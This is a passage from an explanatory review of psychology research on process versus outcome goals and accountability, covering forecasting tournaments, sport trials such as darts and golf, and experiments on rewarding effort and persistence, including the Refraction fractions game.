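Only one of the 61 students told to reach a 21 per cent market share did so, and the group's average share was lower at the end than at the start. Based on the reported averages, the learning-goal group did about 0.6 standard deviations better than the target group over the whole game, and about 0.5 better than the do-your-best group. The target group did not do significantly worse than the do-your-best group, so this experiment suggests that a set score fails to help on a complex task but gives little reason to think it does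 harm.

Students with a learning goal also bought more information and became more confident that they could win a larger share. In a statistical analysis, these two differences accounted for the benefit of the learning goal. But the experiment did not vary either of them directly, and success in the game also made students more confident.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that students told to find six strategies got a hint about how to win, while those told to reach 21 per cent did not. The instructions also mentioned that thinking about strategies leads to better results. The game rewarded students for using several strategies at once. Five worked before deregulation, two others worked best after it, and using more of them won more customers. A fairer test would give everyone the same information and vary only the goal.

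Discouragement may have mattered too. The students rated their commitment to their goal on a five-point scale near the start and again near the end. Commitment fell from 3.8 to 3.3 in the target group and from 3.9 to 3.7 in the learning-goal group. A student with 6 per cent of the market and two years left has little reason to keep aiming for 21 per cent, and could become discouraged without being short of attention.

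Seijts and Latham (2005), in *Learning versus performance goals*, used these findings to advise managers to set a learning goal when a job mainly requires new knowledge and an outcome goal when it mainly requires effort. A novice golfer, for instance, would work on the grip and the choice of club before aiming for a score of 70. Winters and Latham found that a learning goal can lower performance when people already know how to do the task, presumably because they look for strategies they don't need.

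Almost all of this evidence comes from studies of people working alone. *Goal setting in teams* notes that specific, difficult outcome goals generally help teams, but treats the value of learning goals for teams as an open question.

### Having to justify a method

Participants in the business game did not have to defend their decisions. In a typical accountability experiment, experimenters tell some participants that an interviewer will ask how they made their judgements. They tell others that only accuracy will count, and sometimes offer a cash bonus for it.

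The early results mostly favoured process accountability. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a 2014 review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, people who expect to explain their methods search for information more thoroughly and are less inclined to keep investing in something that is failing. In a 1996 experiment on judging other people's attitudes, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that process accountability also led to better-calibrated probabilities. (A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70 per cent likely turn out to be true about 70 per cent of the time.) However, the same people also made more use of irrelevant information. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought outcome accountability gave people a reason to do well without any guidance on how, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

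The advantage seems to depend on the task's structure. In an elemental task, each piece of information, or cue, adds a fixed amount to the answer. For example, a driver might estimate a delivery time by allowing two minutes for each mile and five for each stop, so ten miles and three stops take 35 minutes. Each stop adds five minutes however long the route is.

In a configural task, the effect of each cue depends on the others. For example, a driver predicting whether a road will be icy can't give rain a fixed weight. Rain followed by frost makes the road icy, but neither does so alone.

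*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made better judgements under process accountability than under outcome accountability on elemental tasks, but not on configural tasks. Patil and colleagues cite these studies as evidence that outcome accountability improves performance on configural tasks, which is a stronger claim than de Langhe and colleagues make.

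Their explanation is that people use different mental processes for the two kinds of task. On an elemental task, they can work out how much each cue matters and add up the contributions, which psychologists call cue abstraction. On a configural task, they do better to recall similar past cases, which is called exemplar memory. Juslin, Karlsson and Olsson (2008), in *Information integration in multiple cue judgment*, similarly proposed that people can work out the separate effect of each cue explicitly, but rely implicitly on memories of examples for more complicated patterns. Having to explain a judgement would then improve the adding-up but not the memory of past cases.

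Later experiments in Berlin tested whether having to justify a judgement pushes people towards cue abstraction even when it is the wrong approach. In the first, 144 participants learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary insects were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. The task was configural because the four cues combined by multiplying rather than adding. On each of 250 training trials, everyone saw the correct answer and earned money for accuracy. On 20 unannounced trials, participants in one group had to explain their estimates well enough for a stranger to reproduce them.

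Requiring justification made no difference to accuracy. The results on new insects were about five and a half times as likely if justification had no effect as if it had one. People who had to justify themselves also did not switch from remembering cases to adding up cues, and they were only slightly less confident on the trials that required justification. Justification also had no benefit in a second experiment, which used an elemental task where it should have helped.

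This doesn't quite contradict de Langhe and colleagues. They compared people accountable for process with people accountable for outcomes. The Berlin researchers compared people who had to explain themselves with people who did not, and paid both groups for accuracy. Perhaps accountability for outcomes made people worse at elemental tasks, and accountability for process only avoided that harm. The original benefit may also have been smaller or more fragile than it appeared in three studies. De Langhe and colleagues found that the effects varied with people's analytical intelligence and thinking style.

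### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which is too short for participants to try a method, see it fail and find a better one. The participants were often students with no career or reputation at stake. The experimenters also knew the right answers, whereas a manager who demands a particular procedure may be wrong about whether it works.

Patil and colleagues raise two more problems. First, laboratory participants under process accountability usually don't know what their interviewer would consider a good method, so their safest course is to think through all sides of the question, whereas employees usually know what their manager wants to hear. Second, an interview about how someone thinks can come across as a sign of respect, while a bonus for accuracy does not. Part of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore come from feeling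 respected.

A forecasting tournament run for a US intelligence research agency in 2014 and 2015 avoided some of these limits. Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All received the same 90-minute training in guidelines that had improved accuracy in earlier years, such as checking how often similar events had happened. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

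Half of the process score counted activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, linking to sources and reading news stories on the site. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written explanations on usefulness and on how well they applied the guidelines.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Someone who gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the scores were 0.28 for outcome accountability, 0.33 for process accountability and 0.30 for the mixture of the two. The gap between outcome and process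 was about 0.2 standard deviations. Among individual forecasters it was much smaller, and it was statistically significant on only one of two accuracy measures.

Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the outcome-accountability group was more accurate on the later ones, which a one-session experiment would not have shown. The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first and fall behind later.

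In every group, the forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate, so the advice doesn't seem to have been bad. Yet rewarding people for following it did not produce the best forecasts. Perhaps good forecasters had always tended to read more news and update more often, but those habits were not the main reason for their success. Rewarding the habits would then encourage them without improving accuracy much. Deliberate padding probably contributed little to the activity half of the score, because the forecasters did not know exactly what it counted.

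Feedback may also explain some of the gap. People accountable for outcomes received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those accountable for process learned what had happened, but received a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only at the end of the season. The outcome group therefore had a better chance to learn from its mistakes, apart from any effect of the type of accountability.

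Process accountability did make people better at explaining themselves. Readers who viewed an explanation from the process group changed their own forecasts 10.6 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent for the mixed group and 8.2 per cent for the outcome group. About 85 per cent of those changes were improvements, and the changes helped equally whichever group had written the explanation. An organisation that needs its staff to learn from each other might accept slightly worse individual forecasts in exchange for better explanations.

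### Conformity and deviation

Patil and colleagues describe the choice between process and outcome accountability as one between control and innovation. Someone who has to justify a method can avoid criticism by following the accepted procedure, even if it is poor. People who answer only for results have a reason to abandon a procedure that isn't working, but they may also abandon one that works.

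In an experiment published in 1986, Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen taught participants a simple rule for a task that involved chance. Participants who were accountable for accuracy used the rule less and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can inspire new strategies. That is useful only if a better strategy exists. When chance partly determines the result, a sound rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, and people who judge it by those failures may abandon it for something worse.

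The margin can be narrow. Suppose, for example, that a standard procedure gives the right answer in 80 cases out of 100, and that departing from it always reverses whether the answer is right.

- An analyst who always follows the procedure gets 80 right.
- An analyst who departs from it in 12 of the 20 cases where it fails, and in 8 of the 80 where it works, gets 84 right.
- An analyst who spots the same 12 failures but wrongly departs from the procedure 16 times gets 76 right.

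The last two analysts are equally good at noticing when the procedure fails and differ only in how often they drop it without good reason. Pressure for results is therefore useful where people can tell exceptional cases from ordinary ones, which takes experience and prompt feedback. The forecasters had both, with more than a hundred questions and a clear answer to each.

Intelligence agencies face this choice with much poorer feedback. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe the official standards for US intelligence analysts, which are mostly about process. Analysts should describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. Judging analysts by these standards spares them blame for events that nobody could have foreseen, but it can also become a ritual in which they try to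 convince their superiors of their rigour instead of trying to understand the world.

Outcome accountability also has failings in this setting. Analysts who expect punishment for a wrong forecast may stick close to the consensus, since an agency can't dismiss everybody. Those who have already committed to a forecast may insist that they were wrong only about the timing. But scoring accuracy protects a lone dissenter, who might look careless by the office's standards and still turn out to be right. Tetlock and Mellers think that even rough accuracy scores could reveal failures that process reviews miss.

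Economic theory suggests that combining scores should work better than using any one alone when each is prone to different errors. The forecasting tournament only partly supports this. The mixed group did not beat the outcome group on accuracy, but individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate, and the mixed group's explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

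### Why complexity seems to cut both ways

Learning goals appear to help most on complex tasks, while having to justify a method appears to help least on them, even though both direct people's attention to how they work. A possible explanation is that a learning goal lets people keep any method that works, while accountability, such as having to explain a method to an interviewer, favours methods that people can put into words.

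The studies by de Langhe and colleagues fit that idea, and so do the persuasive explanations in the forecasting tournament. The Berlin results do not, because people who had to explain their estimates kept relying on their memories of past insects instead of switching to rules they could state. The idea also requires learning goals to be more open than they are. In the business game, the students had to find six strategies, and people can usually name a strategy if they can count it.

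The word "complex" probably causes more of the trouble, because the tasks were hard for different reasons. The air traffic task was hard because there was so much to remember while planes kept arriving. It did include an interaction, since one type of plane could use a short runway only if the wind and ground conditions were both right, but that rule was easy to state. The business game was hard because the students had to discover what worked, and then discover it again after deregulation. Its main lesson was additive, though, since each good strategy brought in more customers. The insect task had only four things to look at, but it was hard because it depended on a pattern that people find difficult to state.

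So the two sets of results are compatible. The learning-goal experiments used tasks with many rules or strategies that people could describe once they had found them. The accountability experiments found no benefit from process accountability on tasks where people do better to rely on remembered cases. The learning-goal experiments also compared a learning goal with a target score or with doing one's best, while the accountability experiments usually compared process accountability with accountability for results.

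A direct test would combine both ideas in one game. In one version of the phone market, advertising and new licences would each add a fixed number of customers. In the other, advertising would work only in regions where the company had a licence and spare network capacity. Some students would have a learning goal and others a target market share, and half of each group would have to explain their decisions afterwards. If the explanation about openness is right, learning goals should help in both markets, while having to explain decisions should help only in the first. The most informative result would be if students with a learning goal did well in the second market but couldn't say how.

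## Sport trials of technique goals, personal standards and winning

Skilled athletes often perform well without being able to say how, while beginners may have to think about every part of a movement. Sport psychologists have given both groups goals about technique, personal standards or winning, then measured how well they threw, putted or swam. Technique goals have by far the best average results, but that average depends heavily on a few small experiments with beginners.

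### The average effect of each kind of goal

In *The performance and psychological effects of goal setting in sport*, Williamson and colleagues combined 27 studies with 1,764 participants. To put darts scores and swimming times on one scale, they expressed each result as a standardised difference, *d*:

*d* = (average with the goal − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. Suppose dart throwers without a goal average 20 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and those with a process goal average 26.8. The difference of 6.8 points is 1.36 standard deviations, so *d* is 1.36, the average effect that Williamson and colleagues found for process goals. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a process goal beats about 91 per cent of people without one. The figure is 67 per cent for a performance goal and 54 per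 cent for an outcome goal; 50 per cent would mean no effect.

| Type of goal | Example | Studies | Average *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Keep the elbow still | 9 | 1.36 | 0.57 to 2.16 |
| Performance (sport) | Beat a personal best | 16 | 0.44 | 0.22 to 0.66 |
| Outcome | Win | 2 | 0.09 | −0.29 to 0.47 |
| Ego | Outdo other people | 6 | 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.42 |
| Mastery | Improve, or master the task | 6 | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.28 |

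The last column gives the range of averages that fit the data reasonably well. For process goals, this range runs from a moderate effect to an enormous one, but their advantage over performance goals is statistically significant.

Two studies are very little evidence about outcome goals, but ego goals are nearly the same thing. The two kinds of goal together give eight comparisons with an average effect of about 0.17, so trying to win seems to have a weak effect even with both counted.

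The results don't support Locke and Latham's preference for specific goals. Specific goals had an average effect of 0.37 and non-specific goals 0.72, and the difference was not significant. But Williamson and colleagues counted process goals as non-specific, which raised the average for non-specific goals, and they could not account for the goals' difficulty.

### Why the ranking is fragile

Most of the ranking comes from comparing studies that used different people and different sports. Of the nine studies that included a process goal, five had school pupils throwing darts. Two of those five, both by Barry Zimmerman and Anastasia Kitsantas, produced the largest effects in the review, 2.43 and 2.46. If the nine studies counted equally and these two small trials contributed about 2.45 each, the other seven would average about 1.05, which is still a large effect but noticeably lower than the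 average for all nine.

Goals of every kind had larger effects on novices (0.71) than on experienced players (0.24). Most of the process-goal studies used beginners, which may explain part of the advantage of process goals. For the same reason, the gap between novices and experienced players doesn't confirm the prediction that instructions about method help beginners most.

Results also varied widely between studies. For goal setting as a whole, the average effect was 0.47, but the true effect in 95 per cent of comparable studies should fall between −0.26 and 1.19 (the prediction interval). If those effects follow a bell curve, setting a goal would make people perform worse in about one study in ten.

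Just over half of the studies lasted a single session, and 22 of the 27 took place in laboratory conditions. Several compared people with their own earlier scores, so some of the apparent benefit of a goal may come from practice. Williamson and colleagues included only published work, which tends to favour positive results, and only studies that also measured something psychological. The psychological requirement excluded 27 studies that measured only performance, as many as they kept. But the studies may also have understated the benefit of goals, because people in control groups often set their own, as 83 per cent did in a 1985 experiment.

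Williamson and colleagues class only five of the 27 studies as randomised. That may be an undercount, because at least two of the others, both on darts, assigned people to goals at random.

One of these trials helps to explain the poor result for mastery goals. Ntoumanis and colleagues (2009) gave 138 university students one of four goals: to master the task, to avoid failing to master it, to do better than others, or to avoid doing worse than others. Throwing performance did not differ between the four groups. Williamson and colleagues had to pool the goals to succeed with the goals to avoid failing, which probably hid some of the benefit of the goals to succeed. An earlier meta-analysis that separated them found an effect of 0.38 for trying to master a task and −0.11 for trying not to fall short.

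Even the 0.38 for mastery goals is far below the 1.36 for process goals, although both kinds of goal direct people towards the task and away from their rivals. The most likely reason is that process goals include coaching. A dart thrower with a mastery goal aims to get better, while one with a process goal aims to keep her elbow still. The advantage of process goals may therefore depend on how much the coach knows. The learning goal in the business game likewise came with a hint about how to win.

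### Darts

In the first of their two trials, published in 1996, Zimmerman and Kitsantas taught darts to 50 girls aged about 16. Two groups concentrated on the steps of the throw and two on getting the highest score, and one group of each pair also kept a record of their progress. A fifth group only practised. The girls who concentrated on technique threw better, and were more confident and more interested in darts, than those who concentrated on the score. The girls were not competing with each other, so the trial did not test the effect of wanting to win.

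The second trial, *Developmental phases in self-regulation* (1997), involved 90 girls and introduced two more goals:

- Girls with a **process goal** concentrated on technique throughout.
- Girls with an **outcome goal** concentrated on the score throughout.
- Girls with a **transformed goal** used the score to decide which part of their technique to adjust.
- Girls with a **shifting goal** concentrated on technique first and on the score later, once the movement was supposed to be automatic.

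The girls who shifted their focus from technique to score threw best, followed by those who stayed with technique, then those who thought only about the score. Their confidence followed the same order.

Girls with an outcome goal, like those who only practised, more often blamed their misses on a lack of ability. Those with any of the other three goals tended to blame their choice of strategy or how they had carried it out. A girl who thinks she missed because she moved her elbow, rather than because she is bad at darts, has something to change on the next throw. Process goals may therefore help people with credit assignment.

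But the trial divided 90 girls among nine conditions, an average of ten in each. The movement may not have been very automatic either. *The Role of Goal Setting and Automaticity in Novice Athletes' Development* (Petersen, 2009) reports that the researchers told the girls to switch after 12 minutes of practising the steps.

A trial by a different team did not find the same ranking. Kolovelonis, Goudas and Dermitzaki (2011), in *The effect of different goals and self-recording on self-regulation of learning*, randomly assigned 105 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils to a process goal, a performance goal, a combination of goals or a control group. The type of goal made no difference to how well they threw, though recording their throws helped. These children were about four years younger than the girls in the earlier trials, which may have affected the result. Still, the trial was slightly larger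 than the 1997 trial, and its result casts doubt on an effect of more than two standard deviations.

### A year of golf

Learning most sports takes much longer than one session of darts. Kingston and Hardy (1997) followed 37 male members of an English golf club for 54 weeks. They used handicap rankings to pair the 28 who agreed to training, then randomly split each pair between two groups. One group learned to set process goals, such as lining up properly before a shot, and the other learned to set performance goals, such as completing a round in 76 strokes. The other nine men filled in questionnaires but did not want to give up time for training, so they make a poor control group.

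A golfer's handicap is the number of strokes they may deduct from their score, so better players have lower handicaps. The table shows each group's average handicap.

| Group | Start | After about three months of using the goals | Early the next season | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process goals | 12.89 | 12.05 | 12.13 | 0.76 |
| Performance goals | 11.78 | 11.23 | 11.16 | 0.62 |
| No training | 15.36 | 15.46 | 15.67 | −0.31 |

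The main evidence that process goals work faster is that the process group had improved significantly by the second test, and the performance group only by the third. By the end, though, the two groups' improvements differed by only 0.14 of a stroke. Before the third test, the researchers also taught both groups a fixed routine to use before each shot. Such a routine is close to a series of process goals, so it may have helped the performance group catch up.

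Only the process group improved on questionnaire scales for confidence, concentration and control of anxiety. Its average concentration score rose from 26.7 to 32.3 on a scale from 8 to 48, while the performance group's rose from 29.8 to 30.8. But the process group started lower on all three scales and finished only slightly higher, so some of its gain could be regression to the mean. Neither kind of training changed the golfers' motivation scores. If process goals did help, they probably worked by directing attention, because the men already wanted to play well.

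### Combining goals

Athletes can combine different kinds of goals. Filby, Maynard and Graydon (1999) divided 40 university students into five groups of equal ability for a soccer task, volleying a ball against a wall. One group had only an outcome goal, one had only a process goal, one had both, one had both plus a performance goal, and one had no goal. After five weeks of training, everyone competed.

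The two groups with combined goals did best in both training and competition. According to a summary of the trial, *Multiple Goals Produce Better Performances*, adding the performance goal made no difference, and the students with no goal did as well as those with a single goal. A process goal by itself therefore showed no benefit in this trial, although process goals had a large average effect in the meta-analysis. With only eight people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

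One explanation is that people try hard because they want to win, and know what to try because they have a process goal. In *The effect of multiple-goal strategies on sport performance*, Filby (2006) gave 60 people a bench-pressing task and gave some of them false feedback about whether they were likely to reach an outcome goal. The effect of the outcome goal depended on whether people expected to reach it, and the goal could make performance worse. Combinations of goals again did better than single ones.

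Trying to beat other people can also make athletes anxious. In an experiment where 120 students took an agility test, those who aimed to outperform others were about half a standard deviation more anxious than those who aimed to improve. Process goals have an advantage here because athletes control them almost completely. For example, a golfer can meet the goal of lining up every shot correctly and still lose to a better player.

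### Skilled players who watch their own movements

If process goals work by directing attention to technique, they might harm people who can already carry out a skill without deliberate attention, an ability psychologists call automaticity. With practice, people join the parts of a movement into units that they can perform as a whole. Attending to one part breaks the unit up again, which slows the movement and leaves room for error between the parts.

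Petersen describes a 2002 experiment by Beilock and colleagues in which soccer players dribbled a ball through a line of cones. Talking through the parts of the technique helped novices but made experts perform worse. In a golf experiment published the following year, Perkins-Ceccato and colleagues had players concentrate on the swing for half of their practice shots and on the target for the other half. Less skilled golfers were more consistent if they started with the swing, while highly skilled golfers did better if they started with the target.

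Researchers disagree about whether athletes should think about their technique. Robert Singer advised people to practise and play with a quiet mind, for example by looking at the brand name on a tennis ball instead of thinking about the stroke. Anders Ericsson, who studied expert performers, thought automaticity could stop people improving, because they no longer notice faults they could correct. Zimmerman argued that Singer was mainly concerned with performing a skill and Ericsson with learning it.

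In *Self-Regulated Learning of Motoric Performance*, Kitsantas compared Singer's advice with Zimmerman's among 90 girls throwing darts. The girls who followed Zimmerman's approach, which included analysing their technique and changing goals as they went, did better. However, Zimmerman supervised the research, and Singer's advice might still suit people who have already learned the skill.

Process goals may still help experts if the goals don't break the movement into parts. In the thesis *Goal-setting*, Kingston suggests that skilled golfers use a word such as "smooth" or "tempo" to stand for the whole swing, while weaker players concentrate on one part of it. A successful pistol shooter gave researchers a similar account in the 1980s. The shooter first wrote a list of every step in a shot, then cut it to key words, and eventually needed only one word, such as "trigger".

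The evidence for these broader cues is slight. Over 25 weeks, Kingston trained a professional golfer to use them before each shot. The golfer's preparation became steadier for three of four types of shot, but only the short chip shots improved, and improvement was rated subjectively.

### When to move from technique to results

The dart trial from 1997 suggests that beginners should work on technique first and results later, but it doesn't show when they should switch. Petersen took up that question with 40 people who were learning a tennis forehand. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and then hit 60 balls, so a difference between the groups could not come from some of them having seen better coaching at the start. Petersen randomly assigned them to four groups:

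| Group | Attention to technique | Attention to results |
|---|---|---|
| Late switch | First 40 balls | Last 20 balls |
| Early switch | First 20 balls | Last 40 balls |
| Own choice | Until the learner felt ready | The remaining balls |
| Results only | None | All 60 balls |

The late switchers had the best technique and accuracy, especially by the last phase of practice. They did better than the learners who chose for themselves when to switch. Petersen had expected this because novices tend to overestimate their skill and so may stop working on technique too soon. If that is right, a coach should decide when a beginner is ready to switch, or at least check the beginner's judgment.

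No group stayed with technique for all 60 balls, so the experiment can't show that switching helped. The result would look the same if people simply did better the longer they worked on technique. Only the dart trial compared switching with staying on technique throughout, and it favoured switching. Both studies are connected to Zimmerman, who also supervised Petersen's dissertation.

Zimmerman and Kitsantas also tested the idea outside sport, in a 1999 study of writing with 84 students in grades 9 to 11. According to TIE, a publication for teachers at international schools, the students learned a three-step method for combining short sentences. They circled the new words in each sentence, crossed out the repeated ones and joined what was left. Petersen counts the study as further evidence for shifting from process to outcome goals.

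Focusing on results may become useful before a skill is fully automatic. *Stage of task learning as a moderator of the goal-performance relationship* (1989) places the benefit of difficult goals in the middle stages of learning, when people are settling on their strategies. This fits the air traffic experiments, in which a demanding target seemed to help trainees who already knew the rules.

Sport psychologists tend to combine types of goal instead of replacing one with another. *The what, why, and how of goal setting* (2023) compares 22 published procedures for setting goals with athletes, and eight of them include process, performance and outcome goals. In some, good technique is expected to lead to better personal scores, and those to wins. These procedures are professional advice, and the review does not test whether linking the goals this way works better than switching from one type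 to another. Young athletes sometimes struggle to tell the types of goal apart, so clear labels don't guarantee that athletes will follow the plan.

More recent research has studied goals with no set target, such as seeing how fast one can run. For *The Use and Outcomes of Different Types of Nonspecific Goals in Sport* (2023), Williamson interviewed athletes, coaches and sport psychologists, who said such goals could reduce pressure and make sport more enjoyable but could also be unclear and hard to measure. An open goal might therefore be a gentle way for someone who has just learned the technique to start aiming for results, though the interviews can't show whether it would improve performance.

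For beginners, then, the best-supported order is to focus on technique first and results later, much as some AI developers phase out step rewards during training. The evidence comes from a handful of small trials on simple skills, and the right time to switch probably varies with the skill and the learner. Skilled athletes can also go back from results to technique. Tiger Woods was already one of the best golfers in the world when he stopped concentrating on winning for a time and reworked his drive to try to gain distance and accuracy.

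## Experiments on persistence after effort or results are rewarded

A golfer who reworks a swing may score worse for months, and only someone who keeps practising gets the benefit. Teachers and employers often reward effort or strategy in the hope that people will keep going through such periods. Experiments partly support that hope, but most of the effects are small, and "persistence" can mean several things:

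- **Time on task** is how long someone keeps working before turning to something else.
- **Return after failure** is whether someone tries again, and how well, after doing badly.
- **Over-persistence** is carrying on when it would be better to stop.

The same training can increase all of these, because a student who has learned to keep trying may also keep trying at a puzzle that has no solution. Experimenters have rewarded people with money or points, praised them, or told them where to direct their attention. A result for one method may not apply to the others.

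### Learned industriousness

In *Learned Industriousness*, the psychologist Robert Eisenberger (1992) proposed that effort itself can become rewarding. Hard work usually feels unpleasant, but if a reward often follows that feeling, the feeling takes on some of the reward's value, much as a dog comes to like the sound of its food bowl. People should then mind effort less, even on new tasks.

In one experiment, a ward attendant asked depressed psychiatric patients for help with cleaning and maintenance on eight to ten occasions. The attendant gave some patients a word of approval after every task, and others only after four or five. A staff psychologist then asked the patients to help sort cards, which they could stop doing whenever they liked. Those who had done more tasks for each word of approval sorted for longer throughout the four sessions, although their sorting declined over time. In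 another experiment, children with learning disabilities earned a token either for every word they learned or for every four or five. The children who had to learn more words for each token later worked much harder on a maths test.

An experiment with college students makes it less likely that these people had simply got used to waiting for rewards. Some students worked on difficult anagrams, and each had a partner in a second group. The partner received an easy anagram whenever the student solved a difficult one, and an impossible anagram whenever the student failed. Both groups therefore succeeded equally often, but success took real effort only in the group with difficult anagrams. That group later persisted longer on a different kind of puzzle.

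The habit of effort carries over more to some aspects of later work than to others. Children who earned points for reading accurately later produced more accurate drawings and stories, while those who earned points for reading quickly wrote stories faster. The carryover also depends on who assigns the later task. College students wrote longer and better essays for an experimenter who had previously made them find five differences between two cartoons than for one who had asked for a single difference.

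In most of these experiments, the reward followed success on demanding work. A student who struggled with an anagram and failed got no reward. The results therefore support rewarding achievements that take effort, but they provide much less evidence about rewarding effort that ends in failure.

### Payment for measured effort

To reward effort separately from success, an experimenter has to measure effort. Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, measured it from heart activity. When people try harder, the heart contracts more forcefully, which shortens the time between the electrical signal for a beat and the moment blood leaves the heart. The researchers recorded this interval while 121 people did a memory task for about 15 minutes, watching a series of letters and pressing a key when a letter matched the one from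 one, two or three places earlier.

After each of 15 blocks, participants usually received between 1 and 60 cents. In the effort group, the range depended on the block's difficulty, from 1–5 cents for the easiest to 40–60 cents for the hardest, and the amount within that range depended on the heart measurement. In the control group, the amounts were random. Participants didn't know how the researchers set the payments, and they only had to get half of the answers right to qualify for payment.

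Everyone then did 50 addition problems and could choose the difficulty on a scale from 1 to 5. They knew they would get no money or feedback. The effort group chose an average level of 3.10, and the control group 2.87. This difference was statistically significant after adjusting for how good people thought they were at mathematics (p = 0.029), but narrowly missed significance without the adjustment (p = 0.055).

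The researchers also ran five online experiments with 1,457 people, in which the effort group's pay depended only on the difficulty of the problems they chose. Two of the five gave a significant result on their own. Together, the five experiments showed a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, so the average person in the effort group chose harder problems than about 59 per cent of the control group. At any given level of difficulty, the effort group was as accurate as the control group, so they weren't just choosing hard problems without trying to solve them.

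Even in the laboratory, payment depended more on difficulty than on exertion. A participant whose heart barely responded during the hardest block could still earn 40 cents, eight times the maximum for the easiest block. The random payments may also have discouraged the control group by teaching them that effort isn't rewarded, which would explain some of the difference between the groups. Because everyone did 50 problems, the experiments measured willingness to take on hard work, which may not predict how long people would persist.

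In 2024, Lin and colleagues compared paying people for choosing harder tasks with paying them for performing well. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025) reran the analysis in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"* and got the same main results. They call the evidence limited for the original task once payment stopped, and mixed for an unrelated task.

Rewards may also change how effort feels without changing how hard people work. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, people who received positive feedback as they completed the parts of a task found their effort more rewarding but didn't report working harder.

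### Points for strategy in a children's game

Refraction is a computer game in which children learn fractions by splitting laser beams to power spaceships. O'Rourke, Haimovitz and colleagues (2014), in *Brain Points*, randomly gave new players one of two versions. One version awarded five points for each level that a child finished. The other awarded five "brain points" whenever a child did two of the following:

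- tried a new idea, which the program recognised as two new moves in a row with different pieces
- cleared the board to start afresh
- made one of the required fractions for the first time
- made ten different moves.

Asking for two of these made it harder to collect points by repeating a single trick. The researchers compared 7,500 children in each version.

| Measure | Points for levels | Brain points |
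|---|---|---|
| Median playing time | 89 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Average number of levels played | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Actions of the four kinds, per minute | 2.18 | 2.49 |
| Share of 30-minute players who had struggled early on | 37% | 49% |
| Share who won a hard level that carried no points | 18% | 11% |

Median playing time was a third longer with brain points, but playing times varied so much that O'Rourke and colleagues call the effect very small. The rise in strategic actions is hard to interpret because those actions earned the points. The researchers also could not test how much the children learned.

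The hard level appeared after 30 minutes and carried no points in either version, so it tested whether the extra persistence would continue without a reward. It didn't, as children from the brain-points version spent no more time on the level than the others and were just as likely to quit. They won less often, probably because more of them had struggled from the start. They played for longer afterwards, when points were available again (a median of 381 seconds, against 258), but the difference was not statistically significant. This was the experiment's only test of whether children returned after failing, and just 529 of the 15,000 children played long enough to take part.

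The brain-points version also opened with an animation telling children that struggling makes the brain stronger, and the game praised them for working hard. *Brain Points: A Deeper Look* (2016), a follow-up with 25,000 children, used five versions of the game to separate the effects of the message and the points. The points encouraged persistence, but the animations made many children quit. Awarding points at random didn't work, so the benefit seems to have come from rewarding particular actions.

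The follow-up casts some doubt on the original experiment, which left out any child who quit during the animation. That exclusion probably doesn't explain the result, because similar numbers of children remained in the two versions (7,807 with brain points and 7,684 without). If the message had driven away the less patient children, those who remained would have looked more persistent.

Children could also find easy ways to earn brain points. Later researchers tried to prevent this with "optimal brain points", which depend on how much each choice helps the learner in the long run. This is similar to potential-based shaping in AI training. In an experiment, these points increased the share of people who attempted a difficult skill, kept going after failing and eventually mastered it.

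### Praise for effort

The messages in Refraction came from research on praise. In 1998, Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck gave fifth-grade children some manageable problems, then told them either that they must be smart or that they must have worked hard. The children then did badly on a much harder set. On a final set, which was as easy as the first, the children praised for being smart did worse than on the first, and those praised for working hard did better. The children praised for being smart tended to blame their failure on a lack of ability, while the others took the difficulty as a reason to try harder.

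This is evidence about whether children return to a task after failing, but they received only a sentence of praise, with no payment for effort. The researchers also chose each child's sentence at random, so it didn't depend on how hard the child had worked, as it would if a teacher praised only the children who visibly try.

Three later studies, with 624 children in total, tested the finding that praise for intelligence harms performance and found little evidence for it.

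The main critical meta-analyses concern lessons that teach students a growth mindset, the belief that intelligence can grow. Victoria Sisk and colleagues found in 2018 that such lessons raised academic achievement by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. In 2023, Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne put the average at 0.05 across 63 studies, and at 0.02 in the six highest-quality studies. These weak results cast doubt on the idea that praise for effort works by changing what children believe about intelligence, but they don't refute the experiments on praise.

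### How payment can reduce interest

Rewards can also make people less interested in a task they already enjoy. In an experiment published in 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery school children a certificate for drawing. Later, when no certificate was on offer, those children spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for children who had never received a certificate and 18 per cent for those who had received one as a surprise.

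In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments on this question. In a typical experiment, people work on interesting puzzles, some of them for a reward. The experimenter then leaves the room and secretly records how long they keep working on the puzzles when they could read a magazine instead. The table gives the average effects on this unrewarded time, in standard deviations.

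| What people received | Example | Effect on later unpaid time |
|---|---|---|
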